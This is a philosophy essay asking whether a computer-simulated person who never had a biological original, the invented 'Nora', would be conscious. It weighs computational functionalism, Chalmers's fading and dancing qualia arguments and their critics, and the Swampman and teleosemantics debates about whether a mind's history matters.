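# Would a simulated person be conscious if no original brain had ever existed?

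## What is the puzzle of the simulated person who never had a brain?

The puzzle of the simulated person concerns a computer simulation of a whole human being, brain and body, who was never born and whose brain was not copied from a real one. It challenges computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is sufficient for having a conscious mind. If that view is true, the simulated person seems to be conscious. Many people find this hard to believe, and those who do have to say which part of the computational account of mind is wrong. "Conscious" here means having experience, so that there is something it is like to be that person, which is different from being intelligent or able to talk about oneself.

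Suppose that a team of engineers makes up a possible human genome that nobody has ever had. They put it into a simulated egg cell in a simulated world, and a computer calculates, moment by moment, how the cell divides, how an embryo forms and how its nerve cells connect. The result is a baby, Nora, whom other simulated people bring up. After thirty simulated years, she is a woman with a job and a bad knee. The engineers see none of this, but they can type questions to her and read her replies on a screen. When they ask whether she is conscious, she says that of course she is, and that her knee hurts.

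Nora has no original, meaning a biological person whose brain someone copied to make the simulation. *Scott Aaronson on free will* (2013), a discussion on the forum LessWrong of an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, includes a similar case. A commenter whom Aaronson addresses as Wei proposed putting a real person's gene sequence into a virtual embryo and raising the child in a virtual environment, and suggested using Aaronson's own genes. The child would be something like Aaronson's late-born twin, since no one would have copied his brain. Unlike this child, Nora is not based on a real person's genes.

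The better-known case is the upload. *Consciousness of simulations and uploads: a reductio*, a post on the same forum, imagines a computer simulating the brain of Simone, a member of the public, preferably atom by atom. The post relies on simulated Simone having an original, because it asks whether she still has the feeling of consciousness that she had in her biological body. No one can ask Nora that, because she has only ever existed as a simulation. An interviewer can ask her at most whether she is conscious now.

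Alternatively, the engineers could skip the childhood, write down the complete state of an adult brain, including its memories, and start the machine from there. This ready-made Nora remembers a grandmother's kitchen that never existed, even as a simulation. If her starting state happens to match that of the Nora who grew up, she will give the same answers, though nobody lived the life she remembers. But it is unclear whether anyone could make her. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, points out in a different context that detailed false memories of people and places are hard to produce without a detailed model of them. If he is right, the engineers might have to simulate much of Nora's childhood to create her memories of it, and the two Noras would then differ only in how much of their childhood was simulated.

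Chalmers also has two terms that distinguish simulated people by where their brains are. In the Nautilus interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers*, he explains them with the film *The Matrix*. Neo lives in a simulated world while his brain lies in a pod outside it, which makes him a biosim. Agent Smith has no body in a pod, and his brain is part of the same computation as the simulated world, which makes him a pure sim. Nora and simulated Simone are both pure sims, because neither has a biological brain outside the machine that does her thinking. A pure sim can have an original or lack one. Someone who holds that only living tissue can be conscious can accept that Neo is conscious, so biosims don't test computational functionalism.

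### Computation and simulation

A computation here means a set of states, a set of inputs, and rules that determine the next state from the current state and input. For example, a very small computation can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It has two states, EVEN and ODD, and starts in EVEN. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Given the string 1, 0, 1, 1, it goes through ODD, ODD, EVEN and ODD, and the last state is the answer. Nora's computation has the same form but is vastly larger. If *s* is the complete state of her simulated nervous system and *x* is the input to her senses at that moment, the rules give the next state *s′* = δ(*s*, *x*), and the machine applies them repeatedly.

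Implementation is the relation between a physical process and the computation it performs. A circuit can implement the odd-or-even computation, and so can a coin that someone turns over at every 1. But not just any four events in a row implement it. In his *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his book on virtual worlds, Chalmers says that a physical system computes only if it has a certain sort of causal and counterfactual structure. Each state, together with the input, has to cause the next, and other inputs would have to have led to the states that the rules prescribe. If the second digit had been a 1, for example, the coin would have ended the other way up. A system that would have responded correctly to different inputs has counterfactual sensitivity.

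Computational functionalism is a form of functionalism, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes as the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. Similarly, a heart is whatever pumps the blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. Computational functionalists add that the causal roles that define mental states are computational. Not every functionalist agrees. One could hold that pain has to act on hormones and on the upkeep of a living body, and that no amount of data processing can fill that role. Computational functionalism implies substrate independence, the claim that the material performing the computation makes no difference to consciousness.

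In the ordinary, broad sense, a simulation is a computation whose states and rules track those of another system, as a weather model tracks the air. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, whereas an emulation must also reproduce the internal causal dynamics that generate them, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood episode that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none.

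Nora is supposed to be an emulation in this sense, but she has no original. Researchers could ask how faithful an emulation of Simone is to Simone, whereas Nora only has to be humanlike. For this, Chalmers writes, a simulation need only capture "a way that a human being might have been". He adds that this does not require infinite precision. Biological noise already shifts when a neuron fires, and a person whose neuron had fired a femtosecond later would still have behaved like a human being.

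### The argument for Nora

The case for thinking that Nora is conscious has three premises:

1. *Sufficiency.* Performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever performs it.
2. *Performance.* The machine that runs Nora really performs that computation.
3. *History.* A system needs nothing in its past, such as an earlier brain, in order to be conscious now.

Therefore, Nora is conscious.

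"The right computation" means the one that a conscious person's brain performs, at whatever level of detail matters to experience. Philosophers disagree about what that level is, but the argument requires only that Nora's machine work at that level or a finer one.

The argument is valid, so anyone who cannot believe that Nora is conscious has to reject at least one of the three premises. They can do so without rejecting computational functionalism, although people often suppose otherwise.

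Rejecting sufficiency does mean giving up the theory. Biological naturalists reject sufficiency because they hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that running a program does not supply. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Chalmers answers in the 2024 paper, leans this way. He suspects that felt experience is based in electrical oscillations in neurons, which involve ions moving across cell membranes. A computer that simulates the oscillations has no such ions. Defenders of integrated information theory also reject sufficiency, because on their theory consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, which can be quite different in two machines running the same program.

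Someone can reject the performance premise and still accept computational functionalism. She agrees that the right computation would be enough but denies that Nora's machine carries it out. Godfrey-Smith, for example, suggests that a simulation might represent the brain's dynamics without realising them. Such a machine may also be impossible. Chandaria and colleagues list three claims that must be true for a simulated brain to have a mind: that the brain's relevant dynamics are computable in principle, that physically realisable hardware could do the computation, and that the simulation would preserve whatever functional organisation mental states depend on. They warn against inferring the first claim, as people often do, from the Church–Turing thesis, a principle about which mathematical functions a systematic procedure can calculate. The thesis does not imply that what the brain does is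 such a calculation, which remains an empirical question. Chandaria and colleagues treat all three claims as supports of computational functionalism, but here the claims belong with the performance premise, because someone can deny that any computer could run a human brain without denying that running one would be enough.

Whether a computational functionalist can reject the history premise depends on what "enough" means. On the strictest reading, if the computation is enough, nothing else is necessary, including an earlier brain, so sufficiency already contains the history premise. But a functionalist may mean something slightly weaker, namely that of all the facts about a system as it is *now*, only its computation matters to whether it is conscious. This is still recognisably computational functionalism, since it gives the material no role, but it leaves open whether the past matters too.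 Functionalists can already allow the past to help fix what is in a mind. According to *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, a functionalist may hold that whether a person is thinking about water or about some chemically different liquid depends on which of the two caused her experiences. It is a much bolder step to hold that the past settles whether there is any experience at all, but this doesn't imply that minds must be made of biological tissue. On the weaker reading, then, the history premise adds something to sufficiency, and only denying sufficiency gives up computational functionalism. On the strict reading, a functionalist can't reject history but can still reject performance.

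No one can settle the question by looking at a real case. By September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus had released a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Leong (2026) in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. After programmers used the map to play video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault had to explain in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Size is only part of the difficulty. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) report that neuroscientists cannot yet turn such maps into models that reliably reproduce the activity they measure, and that the paired data needed to learn how to do this do not exist.

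### What the missing original changes

Someone who doubts that the simulated Simone is conscious can easily explain her answers on the screen. Biological Simone was conscious and learned to say so, and the copy keeps talking as she did, like a recording of a singer. Any experience the words express belongs to biological Simone. The doubter can't explain Nora's answers this way, because Nora wasn't copied from anyone. If Nora doesn't feel the pain she reports in her knee, nobody ever felt it.

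We all learned the word "pain" from other people, and nobody concludes that our pains belong to our teachers. So even if the people who brought Nora up ultimately got their language from the engineers, who were conscious human beings, a doubter can't conclude from this that the pain she speaks of is theirs.

Nora's case also avoids the questions about identity that uploads raise, such as whether simulated Simone is the same person as the woman on the scanning table, and whether that woman should look forward to waking up in the machine. In the LessWrong discussion, Aaronson says that for him all the difficulties with teleportation arise when the process leaves the original intact, because you then have to ask whether you would feel pain if you shot your double. These questions are easy to confuse with the question of consciousness. Someone may say "that isn't Simone in there", which could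 well be true, and think she has shown that nobody is in there. Nobody can make this mistake about Nora, because she has no original.

Nora is a program, so the engineers could run two copies of her. Aaronson raises the possibility, without endorsing it, that minds like ours require a physical substrate that nobody can copy. If so, sufficiency would be false, and that would count against Nora's being conscious exactly as it would against Simone's.

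Because Nora had no original brain, the functionalist's claim also has to be stated differently. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, a critical post from the same forum, gives one version of the claim it opposes: a simulation of a human brain on a computer, with the physics perfect down to the atoms, would cause the same conscious experience as that brain. For Nora, the claim has to be that the simulation would cause the experience that a flesh-and-blood woman with the same organisation would have had. That woman never lived, so there is no earlier testimony to compare with Nora's. This should not trouble a computational functionalist, whose view does not require the brain to have existed. Anyone who feels surer about Simone than about Nora is probably relying on some condition about the past, which they should identify.

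### Three meanings of "only outputs"

The engineers only ever see Nora as text on a screen, so one might say that she exists only as outputs. That phrase can mean at least three things, and the odd-or-even computation is a simple example that illustrates them.

"Only outputs" can mean a full run that people outside see only through its outputs. The machine passes through ODD, ODD, EVEN and ODD, and someone sees only the last word, but the earlier states still occurred. Nora's example is set up this way. The machine has gone through thirty years of states of a whole nervous system, and the engineers have read one sentence about a knee. In this sense, there is more to her than the outputs they see.

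It can also mean a stored set of answers. There are sixteen strings of four digits, and anyone could write them all out with the correct answer beside each, then look up 1011 when asked. The answer would be right although nothing had gone through the sequence of states that leads to it. The corresponding lookup table for Nora would list a reply to every possible history of questions, and would do no further processing. (A replay, which drives a machine through the recorded states of an earlier run, is different again, since there the states do occur but do not cause one another.)

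It can also mean answers that someone gets without a full run. For example, one can count the 1s and check whether the total is even. For 1011 the running count is 1, 1, 2, 3. This is still a computation and it gives the right result, but it is a different computation. For Nora, this would mean working out what she would say without simulating her neurons. A language model like the diary model might do it, or a novelist who knew her very well. Aaronson argued to Wei that a character in a novel could say everything that he says and puzzle over the same things, and that assuming there is something it is like to be that character would beg the question.

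The performance premise is plausible as it stands only for the full run. The table does not perform Nora's computation at all. Whether a program with shortcuts performs it depends largely on what the shortcuts leave out. A program that skips chemical detail below the level that matters to experience might still perform the right computation, but one that guesses her next sentence from other people's sentences very likely does not. A computational functionalist can therefore deny that the table is conscious, and doubt that the novelist's Nora is, without giving up the theory. Someone who objects that a list of sentences cannot have a sore knee may be right, but the objection does not show that Nora in the full run isn't conscious.

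## Why think that a simulated person would be conscious?

Intuition gives little support to the sufficiency premise. The philosopher Ned Block imagined organising the population of China so that its people interact as the neurons of a brain do, and he thought it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre that a hundred billion neurons should give rise to consciousness, yet they do. If our intuition would have been wrong about the brain, it may also be wrong about China and about Nora. But this reply gives no positive reason to think that she is conscious. To provide one, Chalmers uses thought experiments in which someone replaces a person's neurons with artificial parts, a few at a time.

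He uses them to defend what he calls the principle of organisational invariance. According to this principle, if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experience. A functional organisation consists of states and rules, as a computation does, but they are divided among components, which can be made of anything. The organisation has to be fine-grained enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. The two systems also have to be in corresponding states, since otherwise your sleeping twin might count as sharing your experiences. If the principle is true and Nora's machine has the organisation of a conscious human brain, then she is conscious and her knee hurts much as anyone's would.

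Chalmers presents the principle as a law of nature. He accepts that a silicon duplicate that feels nothing is logically possible, but argues that the laws of our world make one very unlikely. Nora's case requires only this weaker claim.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

An early version of the thought experiment comes from Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*. Cuda was arguing against the philosopher John Searle, who held that a device reproducing only the formal pattern of neuron firings leaves out what matters about the brain, its causal power to produce mental states. Cuda imagines a series of operations that replace the neurons of a man called Fred with homunculi, tiny people who each do the job of a neuron. Fred is surely still conscious after one operation, so anyone who thinks the patient at the end is not conscious has to explain how consciousness was lost along the way.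 Cuda also considers the worry that after some operation the patient is no longer Fred. That may be true, but it does little to show that consciousness was lost, because a patient who isn't Fred can still be conscious.

Chalmers uses silicon chips and spells out what would have to happen on the way. He calls the argument "fading qualia", qualia being the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. It runs as follows:

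1. Suppose that a silicon system with the same organisation as a conscious person has no experience.
2. Between the person and the silicon system there could be a series of systems, each with one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last, and all with the same organisation.
3. Along this series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades gradually.
4. It does not vanish at a single step.
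5. If it fades, then some system in the middle is conscious and fully rational but wrong about almost everything it experiences.
6. There are no such beings.

Therefore, the supposition in the first line is false, and the silicon system is conscious.

The series in the second premise begins by replacing one neuron with a chip. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals reaching the chip into digital ones, and turn its output back into electrical and chemical signals. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, they can exchange digital signals directly, and converters are needed only where a chip meets living tissue. The fourth premise rules out the possibility that replacing a single neuron could eliminate a whole field of vivid experience. Chalmers points out that if it could, one could also replace that neuron bit by bit, until a few molecules made the difference,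 and that no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump of this kind.

To support the last two premises, he describes Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, as the original person would, but he experiences a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but has only the mildest twinge. He reasons well and pays attention, yet he can never find out that his experience is dull, because finding out would change his organisation. Experience does fade in ordinary life, for example when someone falls asleep, but then their thinking and behaviour change too. People with blindness denial insist that they can see when they can't, but unlike Joe, they have a damaged capacity to form beliefs.

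Searle had described such a patient differently. As chips replace your neurons, you realise to your horror that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice, out of your control, telling the doctors that you see a red object. On this description, your beliefs about your experience are correct. Chalmers answers that no part of the system could be the basis of the horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle would hardly attribute the horror to the chips. A new belief with no corresponding change in the processing would be entirely independent of the brain.

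### Two ways to resist fading qualia

Block rejects the sixth premise. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) reports that Block thinks there is something wrong with Joe, since the processes by which Joe judges his own experience constantly misfire. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his organisation is the same as a healthy person's, but the question at issue is whether organisation alone determines if someone is healthy with respect to experience. Also, everyone we know to be generally right about their own experience has had a brain made of neurons, and it isn't obvious how far this evidence applies to someone who is half silicon.

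Andreas Mogensen's own reply disputes the third premise rather than the sixth. Suppose that having a certain vivid experience is identical to having a certain brain-wide pattern of neural activity, as water is identical to H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that is gradually replaced with gold. At some stage there is no fact of the matter about whether the statue is a bronze, but it is never a statue of anybody else. Similarly, halfway through the replacements there is no fact of the matter about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and it is definitely false that he has any other. So Joe isn't having a pale experience and calling it a bright one. And no one can truly say of any particular neuron that Joe had the experience before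 it was replaced and lacked it afterwards.

This works only if experience is holistic, meaning that its parts are conscious only as parts of a whole. If the surgeons began by replacing all the neurons that carry visual information, one would expect a biological theorist to say that Joe could now hear and smell but not see. Joe would then be conscious but badly mistaken when he talks about the uniforms, and Chalmers's argument would regain its force. Mogensen therefore has to deny that Joe's hearing would stay definitely conscious while his vision did not. He holds that Joe's hearing was conscious only because it belonged to a brain-wide pattern, and that once much of that pattern runs on silicon, it is unclear whether the whole is still conscious.

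Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we cannot locate. They would have to say that one particular neuron makes the difference, and Mogensen offers them an analogy. If someone repeatedly writes a sentence saying that a person's socks are bright yellow, using ever fainter pencil, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until the sentence disappears. Perhaps whatever carries Joe's experience decays in the same way, while what he experiences remains vivid until it stops.

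Mogensen calls both of his assumptions controversial. He notes that Chalmers accepts holism with some caveats but denies that consciousness can have borderline cases. Mogensen replies that evolution led from single cells to human beings by such small steps that a sharp line between the unconscious and the conscious seems hard to believe. He also argues that rejecting holism doesn't save the fading qualia argument. One reason to reject holism is the theory that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for seeing, whether or not the person can report it. If so, people could easily be wrong about their own experience.

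Mogensen's reply seems to succeed as a defence, because someone who already believes that experience is a form of brain activity can describe the whole series without absurdity. But the reply gives nobody a reason to adopt that belief. It also implies that there is no answer to whether Joe's head hurts, for the same sort of reason that a half-gold statue is not clearly a bronze. Some people will find that no easier to accept than the idea that a rational man is wrong about his headache.

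### Switching between neurons and chips

Even if the fading qualia argument succeeds, it shows only that the silicon system has some experience. The system might see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers's second argument, "dancing qualia", is meant to rule this out too.

Suppose that the silicon system does see blue, and that we divide the series into ten equal stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so somewhere two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although at most a tenth of their parts differ. We could then install the silicon version of that tenth in the head of the neighbour with more neurons, as a backup for her own circuit, with a switch between the two. When someone flips the switch, she becomes like the other neighbour in all relevant respects, and her apple turns from red to blue. If someone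 flips it repeatedly, the apple alternates between the two colours. But her organisation is the same in both positions of the switch, so she notices nothing and can't even pause in surprise.

The crucial premise is that a rational person who is paying attention would notice a large change in her own experience. Chalmers thinks that anyone who rejects this must also worry that her own experience of colour is changing without her noticing. The molecules in our neurons change all the time while the neurons keep doing the same job, and if experience depended on such details, ours might be changing unnoticed now. In 1995 Chalmers thought this "dancing qualia" argument was stronger than the "fading qualia" argument, but Mogensen reports that he has since come to prefer fading qualia.

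Block objects that both arguments beg the question. Godfrey-Smith, who more or less agrees with him, takes his point to be that even if new hardware made no difference to behaviour, it would not follow that felt experience stays the same (*Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, 2023). Chalmers treats noticing as a kind of processing, and the switch leaves the processing unchanged, so anyone who ties experience to neurons should expect the change to go unnoticed. An experiment could not settle the matter either. Chalmers says there would be no point in doing one, because we already know that the person would report a constant red. But she would report the same if Block were right. Block still has to accept an odd separation between what people experience and what they can tell about it, which counts against his view, though people may reasonably disagree about how much.

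### Can a chip do everything that a neuron does?

Godfrey-Smith's own objection is that both arguments assume a chip that does exactly what a neuron does, an idea he thinks makes no clear sense. Neurons do more than send pulses to one another. Block, whom he quotes, mentions transmitter chemicals that seep slowly into the fluid between cells, and direct connections through which many kinds of molecule pass. (Block sets these difficulties aside for the sake of argument.) Timing matters too. *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (Godfrey-Smith 2023) gives the example of a neuron that belongs to different groups of cells depending on when it fires. Large-scale electrical oscillations in the brain help determine when it fires, and the pulses in turn affect the oscillations. A chip that copied a neuron's pulses but took no part in the oscillations could therefore still disturb its neighbours.

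Godfrey-Smith thinks there is no answer to how closely the chip must match what it replaces, because two systems can only be more or less alike in what they do. With each new chip the patient will behave slightly differently, for example by reacting a millisecond later or raising her hand a millimeter higher. If her behavior changes, her feelings may change too, "first a little, then a lot."

Chalmers has answered that biological noise makes a neuron's response vary within a range, so a chip that responds within that range does as well as the neuron reliably could. Godfrey-Smith replies that we shouldn't compare single operations, because neurons change how they respond as they work, influenced by the living tissue around them, and small differences compound over time. In 2024, Chalmers lowered the requirement to the one he sets for simulations. The patient need only behave like a human being,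 without large anomalies such as complaints that her experience is fading. In *Simulation Scenarios* (2024), Godfrey-Smith answers that he was criticising the premises Chalmers had actually used, including the claim that a perfect simulation of Chalmers's brain and body would behave exactly like him.

Chalmers has the stronger argument about fading qualia. Suppose the small differences do add up. If the patient eventually complains that the colours are going dim, the chips have failed to preserve her organisation and the argument doesn't apply to her. If she never complains, she is in Joe's position apart from a few milliseconds, and it is hard to see how those milliseconds would make so large an error any less strange. However, Godfrey-Smith's point does weaken Chalmers's answer to Searle, which was that exactly the same processing leaves no room for a new, horrified belief. Processing that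 is only nearly the same leaves a little room, though perhaps not enough for the thought that one is going blind.

A simpler possibility is that no chip could do the job even roughly. This would not refute the principle of organisational invariance, which, as Mogensen notes, is conditional: *if* a system without neurons can share a brain's organisation, it shares the experience. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, separates two views that are easily confused. Block believes that biology contributes something to consciousness beyond any function, which would make the sufficiency premise false. The philosopher Rosa Cao believes that only biological material can perform the functions, in which case the argument for Nora fails at the performance premise instead.

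Chalmers suspects that workable replacement of neurons with chips is possible and may even happen in the coming decades, and he expects it to provide evidence. It would certainly be evidence about whether chips can take over from neurons without disrupting what people say and do, though it would not show directly whether the patients still felt anything. Godfrey-Smith puts the probability that a simulated being could have roughly humanlike experience at ten percent.

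### Why believe us and not her?

Another argument that Nora is conscious starts from the fact that she *says* her knee hurts.

When a woman with a living brain says this, a chain of events leads from her knee through her nervous system to the muscles of her mouth. A full description of how that chain is organised would explain why she said each word, even if it left out what the parts are made of. The same description fits Nora, if her machine performs the computation it is supposed to. Suppose that pain also depends on something the description leaves out, such as ions or living cells. Then only the woman's statement is true, although the same steps led both of them to make it. We too would have said that we were in pain even if we had been built from something that feels nothing, so it is unclear what reason we have to believe our own reports and not Nora's.

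A biological naturalist can reply that the ions *do* make a difference to what human beings say, because they are among the causes of it. In Nora, something else causes what she says. A fuel gauge with a float shows "full" when the tank is full of petrol, because the petrol holds up the float. The gauge would show the same if the tank were full of water, but the first reading was still a response to petrol. In the same way, a human report of pain could be a response to a biological process that *is* pain, while Nora's is a response to something that takes its place without hurting.

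This reply is coherent, but if human reports are like the needle of a fuel gauge, which can't show whether the tank holds petrol or water, they don't by themselves show that the speaker feels pain. We then need another reason to believe them. The obvious candidate is that each of us knows her own pain because she feels it. But Nora will say the same, and the biological naturalist has to hold that we know it and she merely says it, even though this knowledge makes no difference to the organisation of anything we think or do. Other people are an easier case. They resemble me in both organisation and flesh, while Nora resembles me only in organisation. That is a fair reason to be less sure about her, but not to think that she feels nothing.

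The argument from reports is therefore not a proof, but it does mean that anyone who trusts human reports and dismisses Nora's needs a reason that doesn't come from the reports themselves. The argument also applies only to machines whose talk of experience arises the way ours does. It would not support the same conclusion about a program that had learned from human writing which words usually follow "my knee".

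### From a replaced brain to Nora

If the replacement arguments succeed, they show that someone who begins with a living brain stays conscious while surgeons turn her into a machine. But Nora never had a living brain for surgeons to replace, so the stories of Fred and Joe aren't directly about her.

A further step is necessary to reach her, and one can put it like this: for any pure sim there is a possible brain with the same organisation, and surgeons could replace that brain part by part. The first half is easy to grant. By Chalmers's standard a humanlike simulation captures a way that a human being might have been, so there might have been such a human being. In Nora's case we can even say how. Someone puts the engineers' invented genome into a real egg cell, and the brain that grows from it spends its life in a pod like Neo's, connected to a simulated world just like Nora's. By an enormous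 coincidence, every bit of biological noise falls out as it did in the simulation. After thirty years there is a woman in the pod, Nora's biological twin, whose brain has the same organisation as Nora's and is in the same state. No law of nature forbids this, however unlikely it is. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. The twin is conscious, as any woman with a healthy, waking brain is.
2. Surgeons replace her brain part by part until a machine like Nora's does all the work. If the replacement arguments are right, the result is still conscious.
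3. That machine and Nora's now have the same organisation, are in the same state and consist of the same material. They differ only in their pasts.
4. The difference in their pasts makes no difference to whether they are conscious.

Therefore, Nora is conscious.

The second step is larger than it looks. At the end of Chalmers's series each neuron has its own chip, but Nora's neurons are entries in the memory of a computer that processes them in turn. Chalmers extends the series to cover something like this. He starts with one homunculus for each neuron, as in Cuda's story, and has the homunculi gradually take on one another's tasks, keeping written records of the state of each part, until one of them does everything. He thinks the system is still conscious if the marks on paper preserve its causal organisation. The homunculus has its own experiences, which are separate from the system's.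 Whether such records do preserve a brain's causal organisation is a question for the performance premise. The worry about Fred does not affect the argument here, which requires only that someone is conscious in the machine at the end of the operations, even if that person is no longer the twin.

The fourth step, the history premise, is needed to extend the argument to the twin. Someone could accept every replacement argument and still hold that only a living brain can start a consciousness, which a machine may then carry on. Similarly, a candle lit from another can keep burning after the first goes out, while an identical candle that nobody lit stays dark. But the comparison also shows how strange this position is, because a lit candle visibly differs from an unlit one, while the twin's machine and Nora's don't differ in any present respect.

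Chalmers admits that his dancing qualia argument can't rule out a role for history, such that someone born in the southern hemisphere might see green where a physical duplicate born in the north sees red. The argument installs a backup circuit in someone who already has a past, and flipping the switch doesn't change that past. He still finds the idea implausible, because the distant past would have to affect present experience without leaving any trace in the body or anything near it.

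He adds that one *can* vary history in a fading qualia case, though he doesn't say how. One way is to compare a series of women whose living brains lasted for different lengths of time. The first had hers for thirty years before surgeons replaced it, the next had hers for a day less, and so on, down to one who lost hers before birth and finally Nora, who never had one. They all have the same organisation today, and they all say that their knee hurts. If the first woman is right about her pain and Nora is wrong about hers, then along the series the pain either stops abruptly or gets weaker. If it gets weaker, a woman who had a living brain until she was fifteen has a dull ache but insists that it is sharp, and nothing wrong with her now could explain the mistake.

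Someone who believes that history matters might prefer the abrupt stop. She can say that any original living brain is enough, however briefly it existed, and that only Nora lacks one. The line then falls at the point in an embryo's development when a few cells begin to count as a brain. Whether a simulated woman of thirty is in pain now would depend on whether those cells, long gone, were once alive.

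## Does it matter that no original brain ever existed?

It would be odd if a woman's pain depended on a few living cells that are long gone. Some philosophers have a better reason for thinking that the past matters to the mind. They argue that a thought can be about something only because of how the thought came to exist. A few of them say the same of experience. If they are right, the history premise is false, but even on their view, Nora would not need an original brain.

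### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson described the best-known case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica, built from different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and returns their greetings in English. He moves into Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference.

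Davidson still thinks there is a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he never met them, and he can't remember Davidson's house. He also can't mean "house" by the sound he makes, since he didn't learn it in a context that would give it that or any other meaning. This extends the point about water and its chemically different lookalike. If what someone means by a word depends partly on how she learned it, someone who never learned anything may mean nothing. Davidson doesn't see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

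Davidson adds in a footnote that an object created artificially or by accident *could* think. Swampman needs time to acquire a causal history before it would make sense to say that he remembers or thinks of things in the world. After some months in Davidson's house, presumably, Swampman would be able to think about it.

Davidson's reason for denying that Swampman has thoughts doesn't apply to feelings. A newborn baby hasn't learned any words or had any experience of things like houses, but she can still be in pain. So someone could accept everything Davidson says about Swampman's thoughts and still believe that Swampman can feel pain.

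### Why evolution might matter

In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan looks back at a similar case she published before Davidson's Swampman. Davidson was worried about Swampman's missing personal past, but Millikan thinks an accidental double of you would have no ideas, beliefs, fears or hopes because it would have no ancestors.

Her view is one of a family of theories which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, hold that what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions. The philosopher David Papineau, who holds another of these theories, says in *Teleosemantics* that representations are states whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever past versions of it did that led selection to preserve it.

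*Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters, 2014) sets out a problem that a theory of thought can solve by appealing to evolution. Suppose that a certain state occurs in an animal's brain whenever a snake is near. We would like to say that the state represents snakes, but a crooked stick also triggers it. If the state represents whatever triggers it, then it represents snakes-or-sticks, and the animal can never be mistaken. The animal's ancestors survived because the state made them avoid snakes, while avoiding sticks did them no good. This history of selection makes the state about snakes, so the animal is mistaken when a stick triggers it.

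Swampman's brain states have no such past. Millikan compares them to an organ that focuses light for no purpose, which she would not count as an eye. Likewise, she says, an activity that exists for no purpose is not thinking, so Swampman doesn't think.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues in which Swampman was the main thing keeping them from adopting the theory. It adds that, on this theory, Swampman's states lack content, or else he has no mental states at all "except perhaps phenomenal states", meaning experiences. The exception matters because a theory of what mental states are about can't settle whether Swampman feels anything without a further claim about what experience is.

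### Dretske's argument about experience

Fred Dretske added it in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). With the premises that Skokowski sets out in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, the argument runs:

1. All mental facts, including facts about what an experience is like, are facts about what the subject's states represent.
2. A state represents a property only if it has the function of indicating that property.
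3. Functions depend on history, and for experiences the relevant history is evolutionary.
4. Swampman has no evolutionary history.

Therefore, Swampman has no experiences.

Dretske supports the first premise by pointing out that someone asked to describe the experience of tasting a wine has nothing to attend to except the wine. He thinks the felt quality of an experience of blue is just the colour that the experience represents something as having. The second premise is Dretske's version of the teleological theory.

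The third premise depends on a distinction between experience and thought. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult looking from the same angle, because both inherited the same kind of visual system. Only the adult believes that it is a tree, because she has learned what trees are. Dretske compares learning to painting numbers on the blank dial of a speedometer. The needle already moved with the speed of the car, and the numbers make its position usable. So thoughts get their functions from learning, while experiences get theirs from evolution. This makes Dretske stricter than Davidson, because Swampman may acquire a personal past over time but can never acquire the evolutionary history that experience requires.

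According to Peters, Dretske accepts the conclusion. The philosopher Michael Tye, who holds a similar theory of experience, at first thought Swampman would be conscious but later agreed with Dretske.

Swampman would protest that he is conscious. Dretske replies that to become aware *that* one is having an experience of red, one needs the concept of red, and concepts depend on history. Swampman has no concepts, so his protest isn't the result of his noticing anything. This would explain why we should ignore the protest, but it doesn't give us a reason to think that what he seems to be saying is false. For that, we have to go back to the premises.

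### Does it matter that Swampman is imaginary?

Many defenders of teleological theories reply that there are no Swampmen. Peters quotes Papineau's comparison with chemistry, where nobody refutes the claim that water is H₂O by imagining a world in which something else fills the lakes. Papineau accepts that actual Swampmen would be evidence against his theory, unless they were rare enough to ignore for simplicity, as we might ignore rare molecules of heavy water. If he is right, this defence works against Nora only while she remains a thought experiment. If engineers ever ran many simulated people who behaved as though they had beliefs, Papineau would have to reconsider his theory.

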